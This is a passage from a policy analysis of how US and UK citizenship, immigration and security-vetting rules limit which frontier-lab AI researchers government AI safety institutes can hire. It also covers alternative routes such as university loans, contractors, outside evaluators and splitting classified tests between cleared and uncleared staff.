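A DV application can have outcomes between full clearance and refusal. An MP's question in UK Parliament's *Lord Mandelson* (2026) listed the possible outcomes in UKSV's guidance for applicants, which include clearance with aftercare and clearance with restrictions. Aftercare means that officials monitor a particular concern after granting clearance. Officials might ask a researcher with parents in Shanghai to report each visit, or keep her off projects about Chinese models, and either would be much better for UK AISI than losing her.

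The government doesn't seem to publish how often it refuses clearance. In April 2026, an MP asked how many DV applicants it had approved, approved with risk management or turned down the year before. Jarvis described how carefully UKSV assesses applicants but gave no figures, according to Parallel Parliament.

The government's vetting policy, *HMG Personnel Security* (2017), lists four ways someone may be able to challenge a refusal: an internal review, the independent Security Vetting Appeals Panel, a tribunal and judicial review. These help existing staff more than recruits. The panel has traditionally heard cases from people already in post, so a lab researcher whom UKSV rejects before she starts may not be able to use it. Judicial review is slow and expensive, and a court would normally consider whether officials had acted lawfully, not whether she was trustworthy.

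A researcher who fails SC or DV vetting doesn't necessarily have to leave UK AISI. If her post requires only BPSS, the institute could keep her on unclassified work, depending on what the vetting officers found. A security engineer who failed would lose the job.

People who already hold a clearance have an easier time, but they can't take it to any job. The Home Office requires civil servants who join from other departments to meet the level for their new role, so someone with SC who moves to a DV post has to go through the interviews and the financial review. Even for BPSS, the new employer must repeat the identity and right-to-work checks, although it can accept the rest. The department that takes on the risk can also review a clearance early. UK AISI would normally have little reason to do that for a GCHQ analyst with DV, who could probably start classified work there long before a recruit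 from a frontier lab.

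## How many frontier lab researchers the rules exclude

No frontier lab seems to publish its staff's citizenship, so outsiders can only roughly estimate how many researchers these rules exclude. This section starts with individual cases because the American and British rules affect very different people.

### Five researchers

Suppose five engineers at frontier labs in San Francisco want to join a government institute in January 2027. They are equally good at their jobs, and none has debts, a criminal record or recent drug use.

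- Anjali is an Indian citizen on an H-1B work visa. Her employer began her green card application in March 2023.
- Jun was born in China and is still a Chinese citizen. He got his green card in March 2022 and plans to naturalize.
- Mei was born in China and became an American citizen in 2021. Her parents live in Chengdu.
- Tom is an American from Ohio who has never lived abroad. He would like to work in London.
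- Helen is British. She has spent eight years in California on work visas and is moving home.

| | Unclassified job at CAISI | US Top Secret clearance | Research job at UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anjali | No | No | Yes, with a work visa |
| Jun | Not until he naturalizes | Not until he naturalizes | Only with a minister's certificate |
| Mei | Yes | Possible, but slow and uncertain | Only with a minister's certificate |
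| Tom | Yes | Probably, in five to eight months | Only with a minister's certificate |
| Helen | No | No | Yes |

Jun is closer to a CAISI job than the table suggests. The law would let CAISI appoint him to an excepted post and pay him, but CAISI itself asks for citizenship, so in practice he has to wait until he is a citizen.

Even Tom can't apply for the CAISI jobs that require a current TS/SCI clearance, which none of the five has.

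In Britain, all five become eligible for SC on the same day in January 2032, or in January 2029 if the shorter period on UK AISI's careers page is right. Helen's British passport does not help her meet the residence requirement any sooner than Tom.

Naturalizing can make a researcher eligible for one country's institute but harder for another's to hire. India doesn't allow dual citizenship, so if Anjali became American, she would qualify for CAISI but lose the Commonwealth citizenship that makes her easy for UK AISI to hire. Britain does allow dual citizenship, so Helen could have applied to both institutes if she had become American before leaving California.

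### Where AI researchers come from

The best-known data come from MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago. Its staff took papers from NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, and looked up where each author earned a first degree, went to graduate school and found work. For the 2019 conference, they randomly picked 175 of the 1,428 accepted papers, which had 675 authors. They did the same for the 2022 conference, which accepted 2,671 papers.

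Among the 2019 authors at US institutions, 31% earned their first degree in the United States, 27% in China, and 11% each in India and Europe. The American and Chinese shares together rose from 58% to 75% by 2022, the latter figure according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* puts the Chinese share in 2022 at 38%, which leaves 37% for graduates of American universities. If all researchers were citizens of the country where they earned their first degree, CAISI's citizenship requirement would exclude 63% of the best AI researchers at American institutions.

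These figures are now mostly out of date. The 2022 papers were submitted before ChatGPT was released, and the labs have hired a great many people since then.

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed up the 100 of the first sample's 675 authors who had a first degree from a Chinese university and were working or studying at a US institution in 2019. Using LinkedIn profiles and personal websites, they found that 87 were still at US institutions in 2025, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

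The follow-up is good evidence that most of the Chinese researchers who came to America before 2019 stayed, but weaker evidence about the frontier labs. Of the 87 who remained, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. More than half of the company employees were at seven very large technology firms, including Google but also Tesla and Apple, so probably only a few were at a frontier lab.

It also can't show who has arrived since. Sheehan and Zhuang think a growing share of talented Chinese researchers never leave China. If so, the Chinese staff at American labs will gradually become a group who have lived in the US longer, more of them will hold green cards or citizenship, and the rules will exclude fewer of them.

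There is little data on the staff of particular labs. When Meta named the first 11 researchers of its Superintelligence Lab in 2025, all 11 were immigrants and seven had been born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report. If 63% of the labs' researchers were immigrants, a random group of 11 would consist entirely of immigrants less than 1% of the time. But Meta was paying for top researchers rather than choosing at random, so the list may only reflect a higher share of immigrants among top researchers, the people an institute would most like to recruit.

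*Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, looks at founders instead. It reports that 25 of the 42 American companies (60%) on a Forbes list of leading AI startups had at least one immigrant founder. A company with five founders needs only one immigrant to qualify, so the 60% doesn't measure the share of immigrants among founders, let alone among staff.

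### First degrees and citizenship

None of these studies recorded citizenship. Sheehan and Zhuang call a first degree "a rough proxy" for country of origin, which is fair, but it is a much rougher proxy for current citizenship. MacroPolo described 42% of the 2022 authors as "foreign nationals" working in another country, but its staff had checked only where they went to college.

These measures can classify the same person differently. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was born in South Africa, so the Institute for Progress counts him as an immigrant. MacroPolo's method would count him as American in origin because he earned his undergraduate degrees at the University of Pennsylvania. He has been a US citizen since 2002, and only his citizenship matters for the rules on federal jobs.

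Using the country of a researcher's first degree to infer citizenship produces errors in both directions. A naturalized American who took her first degree in Beijing would count as Chinese, although CAISI could hire her. A Chinese citizen who came to Berkeley at 18 would count as American, although CAISI couldn't pay her while she was on a work visa. Which error is bigger depends mostly on age, because many researchers in their fifties with foreign degrees have had time to naturalize, while few in their late twenties have.

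The data also obscure where people live, because MacroPolo classified companies by the location of their headquarters. An author at Google DeepMind in London therefore counted as working for a US institution. She has almost no chance of joining CAISI unless she is American, but she may already have lived in Britain long enough to meet the residency requirement for SC clearance.

A researcher's first degree is even less useful for estimating how many people the British rules exclude. A graduate of the Indian Institute of Technology in Bombay might be an Indian citizen, who can take an ordinary civil service post, or a naturalized American, who needs a certificate to take one.

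### The wait for a green card

A foreign researcher normally needs a green card before she can apply for citizenship, and people born in India or China can wait a very long time for one. Congress limits how many employment-based green cards the government issues each year and how many can go to people from any one country. The per-country limit is based on country of birth, not citizenship, so an engineer born in Mumbai who holds a Canadian passport generally waits in the queue for India.

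Each applicant has a priority date, usually the day her employer started the process. The State Department publishes a cutoff every month, and only people with earlier priority dates can get green cards. The table shows roughly how long people now reaching the front of the queue have waited, based on the November 2026 cutoffs in NoticeWatch's *Visa Bulletin priority dates* (2026).

| Category | Born in India | Born in mainland China | Born in most other countries |
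|---|---|---|---|
| EB-1, including outstanding researchers | 3 years 9 months | 3 years 3 months | No queue |
| EB-2, including people with advanced degrees | 13 years | 5 years 1 month | 1 year 7 months |
| EB-3, including other skilled workers | 12 years 9 months | 4 years 9 months | 2 years 5 months |

Business Today's *US Visa Bulletin December 2026* (2026) reports that India's visa cutoff dates did not move in December and that, in the two lower categories, applicants born in China remain almost eight years ahead of those born in India.

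Anjali's wait therefore depends heavily on her category. If she is in EB-2, she is more than nine years from the front of the queue. Even if the cutoff advanced by a month every month, she would get her green card in 2036, become eligible for citizenship in 2041 and probably receive it in 2042. If her employer had put her in EB-1, she would be about a month from the front and might be a citizen by 2033. A researcher with a good publication record has a decent chance at EB-1, but an engineer whose best work is a lab's trade secret may find it harder to prove that she is outstanding.

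The cutoffs can also move backward. In May 2026 someone born in India with Anjali's priority date could have received a green card through EB-1. The State Department moved that cutoff back by almost four months in June and by another two in July. Morgan Lewis' *US Department of State Releases June 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026) reports that the department also moved the Indian EB-2 cutoff back by ten months in June and confirmed that the year's supply had run out.

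The government is also making it harder to get a green card, the first step toward citizenship. For most EB-2 and EB-3 applicants, the employer must first get a labor certification, known as PERM, by advertising the job and showing that no suitable American worker is available. In October 2026 the government suspended Microsoft, Adobe and six IT services companies from PERM over alleged fraud and said it would reject their new and pending applications, according to Reuters' *US suspends Microsoft, major IT firms from key green card program* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were not on the list, but Microsoft trains its own models and employs many AI researchers. The suspension doesn't affect H-1B visas (Mullick, *US PERM suspension delays Green Card path for Indian tech workers*, 2026), so an Indian engineer at Microsoft can keep working there and still lose her route to the citizenship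 that CAISI requires.

In November the Labor Department proposed making all employers advertise jobs for longer and barring some applications after layoffs, according to *U.S. Green Card Sponsorship Could Get Harder Under PERM Plan* (2026). A lab that cut one team could be unable to sponsor people on another. EB-1 green cards don't require labor certification, so these changes would mostly hurt engineers who aren't well known outside their companies.

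### The wait for citizenship

After five years with a green card, a researcher can apply for citizenship and take tests in English and civics. Until recently this last step was fairly quick. But US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) approved 57,697 applications in April to June 2026, down from 241,326 in the same months of 2025, according to Newsweek's *Green card holders' citizenship approvals collapse before midterms* (2026). The fall was sharpest in some of the places where AI researchers live. The San Jose field office, in Silicon Valley, approved 317 people, down from 9,041 a year earlier.

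Jun has to wait. Advocates for immigrants accuse the administration of trying to keep new voters from the polls, but the Department of Homeland Security told Newsweek that it had ended the "rubber-stamping" of applications and now checks such things as applicants' social media.

The official average wait for citizenship probably understates how long new applicants will wait. IANS's *Indian green-card holders face slowing US citizenship approvals* (2026) gives that average as 12.7 months, but it also reports that USCIS received 54,492 applications in August, approved 15,349, and had 813,453 pending. At that rate, approving everyone in the queue would take 53 months, or slightly less allowing for denials. Jun becomes eligible in March 2027. He could be a citizen in the spring of 2028 if the average holds, but he might have to wait until 2031 or later if approvals stay at August's level.

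He would then be roughly where Mei is now, with no certainty of a clearance.

### Changes to work visas

The administration has also tried to make H-1B visas much more expensive. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on certain new petitions for workers who were abroad. A federal judge struck down the fee in June 2026, and on July 24 an appeals court refused to let the government collect it during the appeal, according to Ogletree, a law firm. The president renewed the fee in September (Anderson, 2026, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*). On September 30 another judge blocked both versions until the government follows the normal rulemaking procedure, according to the Justice Action Center, which sides with the plaintiffs.

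The government had already started that procedure. Bureaucracy Times' *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026) reported a proposed rule with a $103,265 fee, open for public comment until September 24. The fee may therefore return in a form that is harder to challenge.

The fee would probably have little effect on who works at frontier labs. A lab that pays a researcher $1 million a year can afford $103,265 to bring her from Toronto. Under the original terms, people already in the country on student visas who changed status there were largely exempt, and many foreign researchers come to the labs that way. The fee also doesn't change anyone's eligibility for CAISI.

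### An estimate for 1,000 researchers

Take 1,000 technical researchers who work at frontier labs in the United States. The number an institute could use for a given post is:

1,000 × share eligible for the post × share whom officials could vet in time

"In time" here means within a year of an offer. The published data supply only one of the inputs, so the rest are guesses:

- 37% took their first degree in the United States, as in the 2022 conference sample.
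- 85% of those are US citizens. The rest came as foreign students and have not naturalized.
- 20% of those with foreign first degrees are now US citizens. Someone who arrives for a doctorate at 22 might spend six years on it, two getting a green card, five waiting to become eligible and one waiting for approval. She would be 36, and many lab researchers are younger than that.
- 65% of the citizens could get a Top Secret clearance within a year. This is roughly the result if 80% of those with American first degrees succeed and 30% of those with foreign ones, who are more likely to have close relatives abroad.
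- 3% of the citizens already hold a current TS/SCI clearance, mostly from earlier work for the military, an intelligence agency or a national laboratory.
- 95% of anyone eligible would pass a basic background check.

The first three assumptions give about 315 citizens with American first degrees and 126 with foreign ones, or 44% of the pool.

For UK AISI, suppose that 15% of the same 1,000 people meet the standard nationality rules, mainly as Indian, British, Canadian or other Commonwealth citizens. Suppose also that ministers would grant certificates for technical research to nearly all the others, bringing the eligible share to 90%. Since everyone in the pool now works in America, suppose that only 2% have lived in Britain for long enough in recent years to qualify for SC.

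| Post | Eligible | Vetted in time | Left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, no clearance needed | 44% | 95% | 420 |
| CAISI, recruit must obtain TS/SCI | 44% | 65% | 290 |
| CAISI, recruit must already hold TS/SCI | 44% | 3% | 13 |
| UK AISI, research open to any nationality | 90% | 95% | 860 |
| UK AISI, research under the standard nationality rules | 15% | 95% | 140 |
| UK AISI, post that depends on SC | 90% | 2% | 18 |

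For unclassified work, CAISI's citizenship requirement excludes more than half of the pool, and vetting excludes almost no one else. UK AISI can consider twice as many people for the equivalent job, provided ministers sign the certificates. If they signed for only half of the researchers who needed one, the number it can consider would fall from 860 to about 550.

These numbers depend on guesses, so the next table varies one assumption at a time for the CAISI post that requires a recruit to obtain a clearance.

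| Assumption | Range | Left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens who could get a clearance within a year | 45% to 85% | 200 to 370 |
| Foreign-educated researchers who have naturalized | 10% to 40% | 250 to 370 |
| Researchers with an American first degree | 31% to 50% | 260 to 340 |
| American-educated researchers who are citizens | 75% to 95% | 260 to 310 |

None of these changes the answer by more than about a third. The wording of the job notice matters far more. CAISI has about 290 people to choose from if it asks recruits to obtain a clearance, but only 13 if they must already hold one. The 3% behind that 13 is also a guess, but even 10% would give only 44. CAISI can change the wording of the notice without asking Congress.

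Citizenship matters most for unclassified posts. Suppose a quarter of the foreign-educated researchers hold green cards and are seeking citizenship. If CAISI used excepted posts to hire them, as the law appears to allow, its candidate pool for unclassified work would grow from 420 to about 570. The White House's proposal to stop paying new permanent residents would prevent these hires.

For British posts that require SC, the number of eligible researchers depends heavily on where they live. If the pool were 1,000 people at London labs, and half had lived in Britain for five years, the number would rise from 18 to 450. UK AISI would therefore have a much better chance of finding security engineers it can hire at Google DeepMind's headquarters than in San Francisco.

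These figures include researchers an institute could hire but who would turn the job down. If one researcher in 20 would accept a government salary, CAISI would have 14 or 15 candidates for a post that allows the clearance to be obtained after hiring, which is enough to fill it. It would most likely find no candidates among the 13 who already hold a clearance.

Even under the looser wording, CAISI could be unable to hire anyone with a particular rare skill. Suppose only three people at the labs have led the kind of training run that CAISI needs to understand. If each has a 29% chance of being eligible and cleared in time, and the chances are independent, there is a 36% chance that CAISI can't hire any of them.

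## Ways to use researchers whom an institute cannot employ or clear

If CAISI can't hire any of the three people who have led the kind of training run it needs to understand, it may still be able to get help from one of them. It could borrow her from a university, pay a company that employs her, or ask an outside group to run the tests. The US citizenship rules cover only federal employees, so foreigners can use some of these routes. Whichever route they take, Americans still need a clearance to see classified material, and foreigners need the narrow authorization for a single project.

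| Route | Who qualifies | Who usually pays | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (US) | Staff of universities, governments, federal research centers and some nonprofits | The home employer, often with a refund from the agency | Closed to company staff |
| Contractor's staff (US and UK) | Anyone the contractor can employ, unless the contract is stricter | The agency, through the contract | Officials must make the decisions |
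| Expert consultant (US) | Anyone the government may lawfully pay | The agency | Temporary or occasional work only |
| Guest researcher at NIST | Americans, and foreigners whom NIST approves | The home employer, a university or a fellowship | NIST can shorten the stay |
| Outside evaluator (US and UK) | Anyone the evaluator can employ | The evaluator, its donors or a contract | Needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model |
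| US Tech Force | US citizens and nationals | The agency that takes the recruit | No help to foreigners |
| Secondment (UK) | Staff of any organization willing to lend them | Whichever side agrees to | Conflicts of interest |
| Research grant (UK) | Outside researchers, including some abroad | The institute and its partners | No access to government secrets |

### Loans from universities and nonprofits

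The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) lets a federal agency borrow someone from an outside employer for up to two years and extend the loan for up to two more. The agency doesn't have to hold a competition, so CAISI could choose the person before starting the paperwork.

Few frontier lab researchers work for an employer that can lend them to CAISI under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. According to eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, agencies can borrow staff from state, local and tribal governments, universities, federally funded research centers and certain nonprofits. Companies don't qualify, so Anthropic and Google can't lend anyone this way. OpenAI has a nonprofit parent, but its researchers work for the company. A nonprofit also qualifies only if one of its main functions is to offer services such as research or advice to governments,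 or to universities concerned with public management.

A lab researcher could quit and join a university, which could then lend her to the government. She would first have to work there for at least 90 days in a career position, and a graduate research assistantship would not count. Agencies then take three to six months on average to process a loan, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *IPA Agency and Candidate Guidebook* (2024), which draws on an exchange program the nonprofit ran from 2021 to 2023. Someone who left OpenAI in January might therefore reach CAISI between July and October. The loan would end automatically if she quit the university.

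A university that hired a researcher only to send her to CAISI would be stretching the personnel exchange program beyond its intended use. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* guidance tells agencies not to arrange assignments to suit an employee's personal interests, and the researcher is supposed to have a job to return to.

The two employers can split the cost however they like. In the Partnership's example, a researcher's pay and benefits cost $200,000 a year and each side pays half. CAISI's $100,000 share would be 1% of its $10 million budget. A foundation can also pay the home employer, although most agencies have no authority to accept foundation money themselves. A foundation whose wealth is mostly shares in an AI lab would be an awkward choice to fund someone who tests that lab's models.

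Most borrowed staff come on a "detail", so they remain employees of their home institution. A detailee can lead a project and assign work, but she can't carry out performance reviews or discipline federal employees. Criminal conflict-of-interest law applies to her too, so she can't take part in a matter that affects the finances of her home employer or of any organization with which she is discussing a job. Discussing a return to her old lab could therefore bar her from testing its models.

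Whether a noncitizen can come on a detail depends largely on the agency. The IPA regulation has no citizenship requirement, and a detailee's home employer pays her salary, so the appropriations pay restriction doesn't obviously apply. But the National Science Foundation (NSF), which borrows many of the scientists who run its grant programs, requires detailees to be US citizens under its *Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) Assignments* policy. Yet one of NSF's vacancy notices accepted noncitizens who signed an affidavit that they met the criteria in the spending laws. NSF doesn't seem to have settled on one rule, so CAISI probably has some room to choose its own.

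An institute would have less flexibility if it gave the borrowed researcher a temporary federal appointment, because she would then be a federal employee and the pay restriction would apply in full.

### Contractors and consultants

CAISI could pay a company that employs a foreign researcher, since neither citizenship rule covers contractors' staff. The contract could still require the staff to be citizens, and an official would probably ask for that if the work involved unreleased models.

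Federal contracting rules generally bar officials from supervising a contractor's staff as if they were employees, and from delegating decisions reserved for the government. A contractor could build a test of AI agents and report the scores, but a CAISI official would have to decide what to advise the White House. These rules make contractors harder to use for work that changes daily, because switching to a different test, which an employee could simply suggest to a colleague, may require someone to amend the contractor's task order.

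To do classified work, a company needs a facility clearance as well as cleared staff. Facility clearances are slow to get, and foreign investors can complicate the process. Defense contractors already have the clearance and the staff, so they have a large head start over a small AI testing firm with better researchers.

Consulting does very little to help foreigners get around the hiring rules. Agencies can appoint experts temporarily or for a few days a month, but a consultant whom an agency appoints and pays is a federal employee. The pay restriction therefore excludes a researcher on an H-1B visa from this work, just as it would from a permanent job.

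The route is more useful for an American who wants to keep her job at a lab. If she works for the government on no more than 130 days a year, some ethics rules are less strict. She still can't work on matters that affect her employer's finances, and a harsh report on a rival's model might well affect them. She could probably advise on statistics or test design, but not on her employer's model, which she knows best.

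### Guest researchers at NIST

NIST relies on outsiders much more than most agencies do. According to Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026), NIST's two main campuses have about 3,360 employees and 4,140 visiting associates. NIST scientists estimate that several hundred of these people are not US citizens. CAISI has offered guest researcher arrangements since December 2025, and at the time they must have looked like the best route for foreign researchers.

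Within about a month, NIST had started to restrict them. Boulder Reporting Lab's *At Boulder's NIST, three-year cap on international researchers sparks fears* (2026) reported that the agency was limiting foreign graduate students and postdocs to three years. Senior managers would also have to approve the agreements that give these researchers access to the labs. A science PhD takes five to seven years, so one source said the cap "basically bans all foreign national grad students".

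Managers told staff about the policy only verbally. Researchers heard that reviews would begin in late March with people from China, Russia, Iran and three other "high-risk" countries, and end late in the year with Australians, Britons, Canadians and New Zealanders. NIST scientists understood that the policy covered even green card holders. A separate rule already barred noncitizens from the labs after hours, according to Boulder Reporting Lab's *Representatives press NIST for answers on limits to international researchers* (2026).

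In a letter to NIST's acting director, House Science Committee Democrats (2026) objected that the policy would also hurt American companies. Industry researchers use NIST's facilities, and in new fields many of those researchers are foreign.

NIST then retreated, at least partly. Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) reported that on March 6 the acting director, Craig Burkhardt, told staff in an email that there was no explicit ban on researchers from any country and no cap on how long they could stay. The email is hard to reconcile with NIST's earlier statements and actions. The head of one NIST laboratory had confirmed the policy at a town hall meeting, according to several people there, and a spokesperson had defended "the policy changes" in February. NIST had also shortened some researchers' agreements, and by mid-March it had not restored the original dates. Burkhardt wrote that the agency was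 still reviewing its security rules.

Some foreign researchers left anyway, and the chief executive of Icarus Quantum, a quantum computing company, announced that it would leave Colorado to find other facilities.

Arvind Raman, then the nominee to run NIST, told senators at a hearing in March that he knew of no such policy. He promised access to "the best talent", with safeguards for research security, but wouldn't commit to keeping the university program that brings in many of the students. Raman now runs NIST and, temporarily, CAISI, so he is well placed to decide how open they will be to foreign guests.

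Even if he welcomes them, Anjali, the Indian engineer on an H-1B visa, could come only if her lab kept employing her, because her visa depends on it. CAISI has an office in downtown San Francisco, so she might not need to move. But she would be testing AI models while employed by a company that makes them, and OpenAI would be reluctant to give CAISI an unreleased model if an Anthropic engineer worked there. CAISI could sensibly have her improve its methods or test models that anyone can download.

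Many visiting scientists use the J-1 exchange visa, and a new rule limits their stay to four years unless the government approves an extension, according to AIP's *Duration of status primer*.

### Outside evaluators

An institute can avoid having to hire these researchers itself by working with an outside group that tests models, such as the nonprofit METR. Such a group can employ any foreigner with the right to work in the country. If its donors give enough, it can also pay more than the government and hire faster. NIST wants CAISI to work with AI evaluators to improve its measurements in cybersecurity and biology.

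NIST and the outside evaluator often sign a cooperative research agreement. Under such an agreement, NIST can contribute staff time, equipment and facilities but not money, so the evaluator has to find its own funding. Developers decide whether the evaluator sees an unreleased model. CAISI can encourage a lab to grant access, but it has little leverage because its own access is voluntary.

An outside group can usually publish its findings, which is an advantage over a government team. US officials can generally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. If a CAISI engineer without a clearance found a new way for a model to attack a power station, officials could classify the result, and she might lose access to her own work. They would have much less power to classify the same finding if a nonprofit made it without government help. When a finding is dangerous,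 this freedom to publish is a reason for caution about relying on outside groups as well as an advantage.

### The US Tech Force

The Tech Force is a federal program that recruits technologists for agencies with help from companies, and OPM lists xAI as a partner. A USAJOBS notice that appears to be for the program accepts only citizens and nationals, so foreign researchers can't apply, even green card holders who pass the pay restriction.

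The Tech Force could speed up the hiring of Americans. *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, says that the program can use a special authority to hire quickly, but that clearances will probably cause delays. It proposes using interim clearances, which would help Tom, the engineer from Ohio, more than Mei, whose parents live in China. Another USAJOBS notice says that clearance requirements vary by agency, so Mei might do better with an unclassified post.

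OPM finds the recruits, but the agencies have to pay them. CAISI has a small budget and may struggle to compete for recruits with the Pentagon or the Treasury. LawAI suggests that Congress fund the posts directly and that OPM match recruits to agencies. Both changes would help a small center.

### Secondments and contractors in Britain

UK AISI needs these routes less because it can hire most foreign researchers directly. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes four of the institute's experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. In Washington, people with TS/SCI access would do some of the same work.

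The British government uses people who are not civil servants. When ministers counted visa holders in the department that used to house the institute in February 2026, they left out contractors and staff on loan, which suggests that the department had both. Staff on loan remain employees of their own organization, and the two sides agree on who pays them. Companies can lend staff to the British government, so Google DeepMind could lend it an engineer, which no American lab can do for the US government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA).

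The conflict of interest would be severe, though. UK AISI would have to keep her away from DeepMind's models, where her judgment might be biased, and from other labs' models, whose secrets would interest her employer. She could work on safety research that UK AISI plans to publish, and perhaps build tools. A secondee from a university would raise far fewer of these problems.

The ban on aliens applies to employment under the Crown, so it may not cover an American whose employer is a British university or a contractor. The department can still set its own nationality conditions. Contractors and secondees also have to pass BPSS, and those who need SC face the same residence requirement as civil servants.

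### The San Francisco office

In 2024 the British government announced that its institute would open an office in San Francisco that summer. TechRadar's *UK AI Safety Institute to open new US office* reported that a research director would lead a small technical team there. UK AISI's *Announcing our San Francisco office* gave hiring "more top talent" and working more closely with the American institute as reasons.

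The law that bars aliens from the British civil service makes an exception for suitable posts abroad. UK AISI could therefore employ Tom at such an office in San Francisco without a minister's certificate, and he wouldn't need a visa.

A British office in San Francisco doesn't help with vetting. Tom could work there for ten years without gaining any of the UK residence he needs for SC clearance. The office wouldn't get around export controls either, because American rules treat an agency of a foreign government as a foreign person, even if its office is in California and its staff are American. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, such an office would presumably have needed a license, like everyone in London.

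It is unclear how many people, if any, now work in the office. The reasons for hiring in San Francisco are as good as they were in 2024, but there is less reason to be near the American institute, CAISI, because it has lost staff and still had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### Grants and foreign partners

UK AISI can also pay people to do research where they already are. Its Alignment Project, launched in 2025 with about £15 million from governments, companies and charities, funds outside research on making AI systems behave as intended. A professor in Toronto can accept a grant without moving, changing citizenship or filling in a vetting form.

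A grant does not give a researcher access to confidential models or government files. The institute also gives up much of its control, because the grant holder chooses her own methods and may take a year to produce a result. Grants suit basic research on alignment, but they would not work for testing a model that a company plans to launch in three weeks.

An institute can also draw on researchers at foreign governments' institutes. UK AISI announced a deeper partnership with Australia's AI Safety Institute in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany in June. A German researcher who needs a certificate to join UK AISI could in principle contribute through a German body instead, if both governments agreed on what she could see.

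### Splitting work between cleared and uncleared staff

Any of these people can contribute to a classified test if an institute separates the parts that are secret from those that are not. Suppose CAISI wants to know whether a model can attack the control system of a power station, and the details of the real system are classified. It could work as follows:

1. Uncleared engineers write the software that runs the model, gives it tools and scores its answers.
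2. They build a stand-in from public manuals, with an invented power station, and debug the software on that.
3. They freeze the code and send it to a classified network.
4. Cleared staff insert the real system and run the test.
5. A classification officer approves a summary that the uncleared engineers can read.

The last step causes the most trouble. Suppose the model succeeds at 30 of 40 tasks on the stand-in but only 4 of 40 on the real system. The real tasks may be harder, or the model may have seen public tasks similar to the stand-in's in training. A tool may also have kept crashing, which would make the score invalid. The engineers who wrote the tool could tell from the logs whether it crashed, but they can't be shown the logs because these contain details of the real system.

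They can reduce this problem by having the software record error types and running times in a separate file that contains nothing secret, in a format the classification officer approves in advance. This will catch a crash, but not a model that misreads a classified diagram for a reason nobody anticipated.

Summaries that are harmless individually can reveal something secret when combined. A single score may be unclassified, but a list of scores by type of power station shows an enemy which ones to attack. Officials therefore have reason to release less than the engineers want.

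The institute also has to maintain two copies of the software, the models and the computers that run them. Each time an engineer fixes a bug, someone has to check the new version and transfer it to the cleared team, which has to use the broken version until then. Standard tools make this easier. In June 2026 UK AISI released parts of its research software as an "Engineering Playbook", building on Inspect, its free testing toolkit. A cleared team in another agency can install these without asking an uncleared colleague to send them, though it must still review the code.

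Classified testing also depends on a few people. The 30 days of early access that Executive Order 14409 allows come to about 21 working days. If a team has three cleared researchers and each classified test takes three days of one person's time, it can run 21 tests. If one researcher leaves, it can run only 14, and finding a replacement could take months. Twenty more uncleared engineers would improve the tests, but the team couldn't run more of them unless the engineers also made each test quicker to run.

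It therefore makes sense to do as much of the work as possible on the unclassified side. Researchers may be able to answer most of the question with a good stand-in. Cleared staff would then need to check only a few cases and would have time to do so properly.

### Who ends up doing the work

NIST's dispute over guest researchers is the clearest evidence of a shift toward citizens. A senior scientist told Physics Today that higher-ups had advised staff to bring in a US citizen, have the foreigner train the newcomer, and "then get rid of the foreigner". The advice concerned the whole agency and mostly affected physicists, so it doesn't show that CAISI lost anyone, but CAISI's foreign guests would come through the same system.

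Some posts outside the federal payroll now require citizenship too. SURA, a group of universities that employs researchers to work at NIST, lists US citizenship, a master's degree and two years' experience as requirements in its notice for a *NIST PREP Research Associate in Performance of Machine Learning and AI Implementation*. The job pays $84,480 and isn't at CAISI. Neither citizenship rule required the citizenship condition, because the researcher would work for the universities.

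The national laboratories stand to gain from these barriers. Those that count as federally funded research centers can lend staff under the IPA, and many of their scientists already hold clearances. A CAISI manager who needs a cleared biologist next month will find it far easier to borrow one from a laboratory than to clear one from OpenAI.

The Department of Energy's *PF 2026-13 Contractor Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) and Detail Assignments Approval* requires the Energy Secretary to approve every loan of laboratory contractors to the White House, however short, and some loans to other agencies. This could soon affect CAISI, because the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). ABC News reported in November that officials had been asked to report there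 informally. If they borrowed a laboratory scientist to work with them there, the Secretary would have to approve the loan.

There is less evidence of a shift toward defense contractors. CAISI's requirement for current TS/SCI clearances and the cost of getting a facility clearance both favor their staff, so it is reasonable to expect contractors and laboratories to do a growing share of classified testing. But nobody has measured that share, and CAISI hasn't published a breakdown of who does its work. The government also can't say how common IPA loans are, because GAO found in 2022 that OPM lacked complete and accurate data on them.

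CAISI currently depends on these routes more than it might like. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* listed six teams on September 30, 2026, and none was hiring. One of them, Applied Systems, also takes researchers through the National Academies' associateship program, which accepts applications in February and August. NIST has normally reserved its associateships for US citizens who have recently finished a PhD.

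## Whether the restrictions are justified for AI evaluation work

Using contractors, borrowed staff and split teams costs an institute time and control. That may be worth it if the restrictions prevent serious leaks. The case for them has four premises:

1. Government AI institutes hold secrets worth stealing.
2. People with foreign ties are more likely to disclose those secrets.
3. Vetting can identify the people who would.
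4. No cheaper safeguard works as well.

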